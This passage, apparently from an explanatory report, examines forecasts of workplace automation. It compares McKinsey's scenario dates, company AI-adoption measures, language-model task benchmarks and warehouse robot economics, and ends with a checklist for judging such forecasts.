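Suppose machines can first do an activity in 2027, a product that does it goes on sale in 2030, and the product becomes cheaper than US workers in 2035. If it then takes 12 years for half of the eventual buyers to adopt the product, they will have it by 2047. In a country with lower wages, the product would become cheaper than workers later, so adoption would also be later.

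The early scenario uses fast assumptions at every stage and the late scenario uses slow ones, so the differences add up. The table gives the dates by which McKinsey expected half of the world's current work activities to be automated. The later set is from *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023).

| Report | Early scenario | Midpoint | Late scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2035 | 2055 | 2075 |
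| 2023 | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 |

The midpoint moved from 2055 to 2045 in six years. The new midpoint is well within the old range, so readers who remembered the range had less reason to be surprised than those who remembered only 2055. The main reason for the change was progress in generative AI, which affects office work far more than lifting and carrying, so the change isn't evidence that warehouse robots will arrive ten years sooner.

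McKinsey's recent reports include scenarios for the share of working hours automated by 2030. A 2026 European follow-up to the study by Yee and colleagues covers ten countries, where existing technology could automate 58% of working hours. The follow-up assumes that 25% of hours will be automated by 2030 in its midpoint scenario and 15% in a slower one. Companies would therefore automate 26% to 43% of the feasible hours within a few years, compared with 7.5% over ten years in the invented sector.

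Even this range leaves out the model's fastest and slowest scenarios. The US study includes an index of how far automation could affect each skill by 2030. According to Yee and colleagues, the index for the median skill nearly doubles from about 28% in the midpoint scenario to 51% in the faster, early scenario. The feasibility figure also depends on which expert estimates are used. Yee and colleagues explain in an endnote that the 57% for the United States comes from the more cautious set. The more optimistic set gives 60% to 70% of hours worldwide.

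Software accounts for most of these totals. Robots account for only 13 of the 57 percentage points, even under McKinsey's broad definition of a robot. That is close to Anthropic's estimate that robots could handle 11% of all US hours without a purpose-built space. In the European study, robots account for 18% of the value of automation by 2030, partly because they need more money up front and take longer to install. If value were proportional to hours, robots would do about 4.5% of all hours in the midpoint scenario, or a third of the 14% they could do. The true share of hours is probably somewhat higher, because physical work tends to pay less. A forecast for warehouses should start from figures like these rather than the 25%.

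The midpoint also looks fast compared with Bick and colleagues' estimate that generative AI saves 1.6% of working hours in US transportation and warehousing. That estimate excludes robots and older software and covers a different region, so it can't disprove the European forecast. But uptake in logistics would have to grow very quickly to approach 25% by 2030.

McKinsey's European study values automation at up to $1.9 trillion a year by 2030. That figure is the wages paid for the automated hours, before subtracting what the machines cost to buy or run. By the same method, the robot cell that replaces $135,000 of labour on two shifts would count as $135,000 of value, although it costs $131,400 a year and saves its owner only $3,600.

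### Comparing machines with AI software

AI software is a useful comparison because researchers have measured both what it can do and how many companies use it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. The worker ratings that Sartor and colleagues used come from this paper.

On average, the workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. The data end in the third quarter of 2025, and the averages include weaker models, so today's best models should do better. If the pace of progress continues, 88% to 97% of the best models' answers would be good enough to use without edits by 2030.

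Yu and colleagues measured adoption from the annual reports that companies must file with the US securities regulator. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to score each company's passages about AI from 1 (no evidence of current use) to 5 (AI is central to strategy and embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production and expected financial results from it.

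Technology companies made up two-thirds of those scoring 5 but only about 16% of the sample. That implies that roughly 4% of all other companies, a group that includes most transport firms, scored 5. Yu and colleagues count Amazon as a technology company, so the 4% rate excludes the largest user of warehouse robots.

Sartor and colleagues compare the 50% with the 11% to show that adoption lags far behind capability. Adoption does lag, but the 39-point difference doesn't measure the uptake gap, because the 50% is a share of answers to tasks and the 11% is a share of companies. A company can score 5 because AI chooses the advertisements it shows, even if people still do nearly all of its office work. A company that scores 2 may have thousands of employees who use chatbots every day.

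Some of the reasons for the lag also apply to machines. Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information needed for each task, and they note that collecting it in a real company can be difficult or expensive. A robot trial in which engineers set out the items in advance has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues also find that profit margins follow a J-shaped pattern, lower at middling levels of AI adoption and higher at deep ones, though they don't claim that AI caused this. But reorganising work around any new technology can cost money before it saves any, as Walmart's experience suggests, and some companies may give up before they see the savings.

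The speed of software adoption doesn't carry over to warehouse automation. A company can give a program to 10,000 employees in a week and cancel it a month later, without waiting for a conveyor to wear out or a new building to open. Even software can spread slowly. Yee and colleagues report that only about one in five companies ran most of their applications in the cloud in 2023, although the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s. Robots that need new buildings are unlikely to spread faster than that. Mobile robots that fit into existing buildings might, especially in large warehouses that repeat the same task thousands of times a day.

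Mertens and colleagues find that language models improve gradually across short and long tasks alike, so a company can anticipate the change. Robots could improve just as gradually and uptake could still jump, because raising the success rate from 95% to 99% can turn no saving into a large one, as in the earlier picking example. A forecast that extends the trend in past purchases could miss that jump, so success rates are worth tracking too.

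### A checklist for judging a forecast

- **Unit:** Check whether the forecast counts hours, tasks, jobs, firms or sites. A company that automates a quarter of its sites may have automated only 6% of its work.
- **Date:** Check what is supposed to happen by then. Machines may be able to do a task years before they become cheaper than workers, and become cheaper years before most companies have installed them.
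- **Conditions:** Look for assumptions about buildings, goods, laws and demand. A forecast for driverless trucks in Texas doesn't apply to California, and a forecast for new warehouses doesn't apply to old ones.
- **Cost basis:** The comparison should use the full cost of labour on one side, and integration, upkeep and exceptions on the other. It should also give the number of hours a week the machine runs.
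- **Range:** Ask for a low and a high figure, and whether the forecaster allowed for several assumptions being wrong in the same direction. A single number such as 4.5% hides a range that could run from under 1% to 15%.
- **A result that would prove it wrong:** The forecaster should name one in advance, with a date early enough to be useful. In the invented sector, the two curves give uptake of 1.1% and 2.4% after five years. If a count of the work machines do in year 5 came to only 0.5%, the forecaster should drop the 4.5% forecast for year 10 and find out which of the shares was too high.
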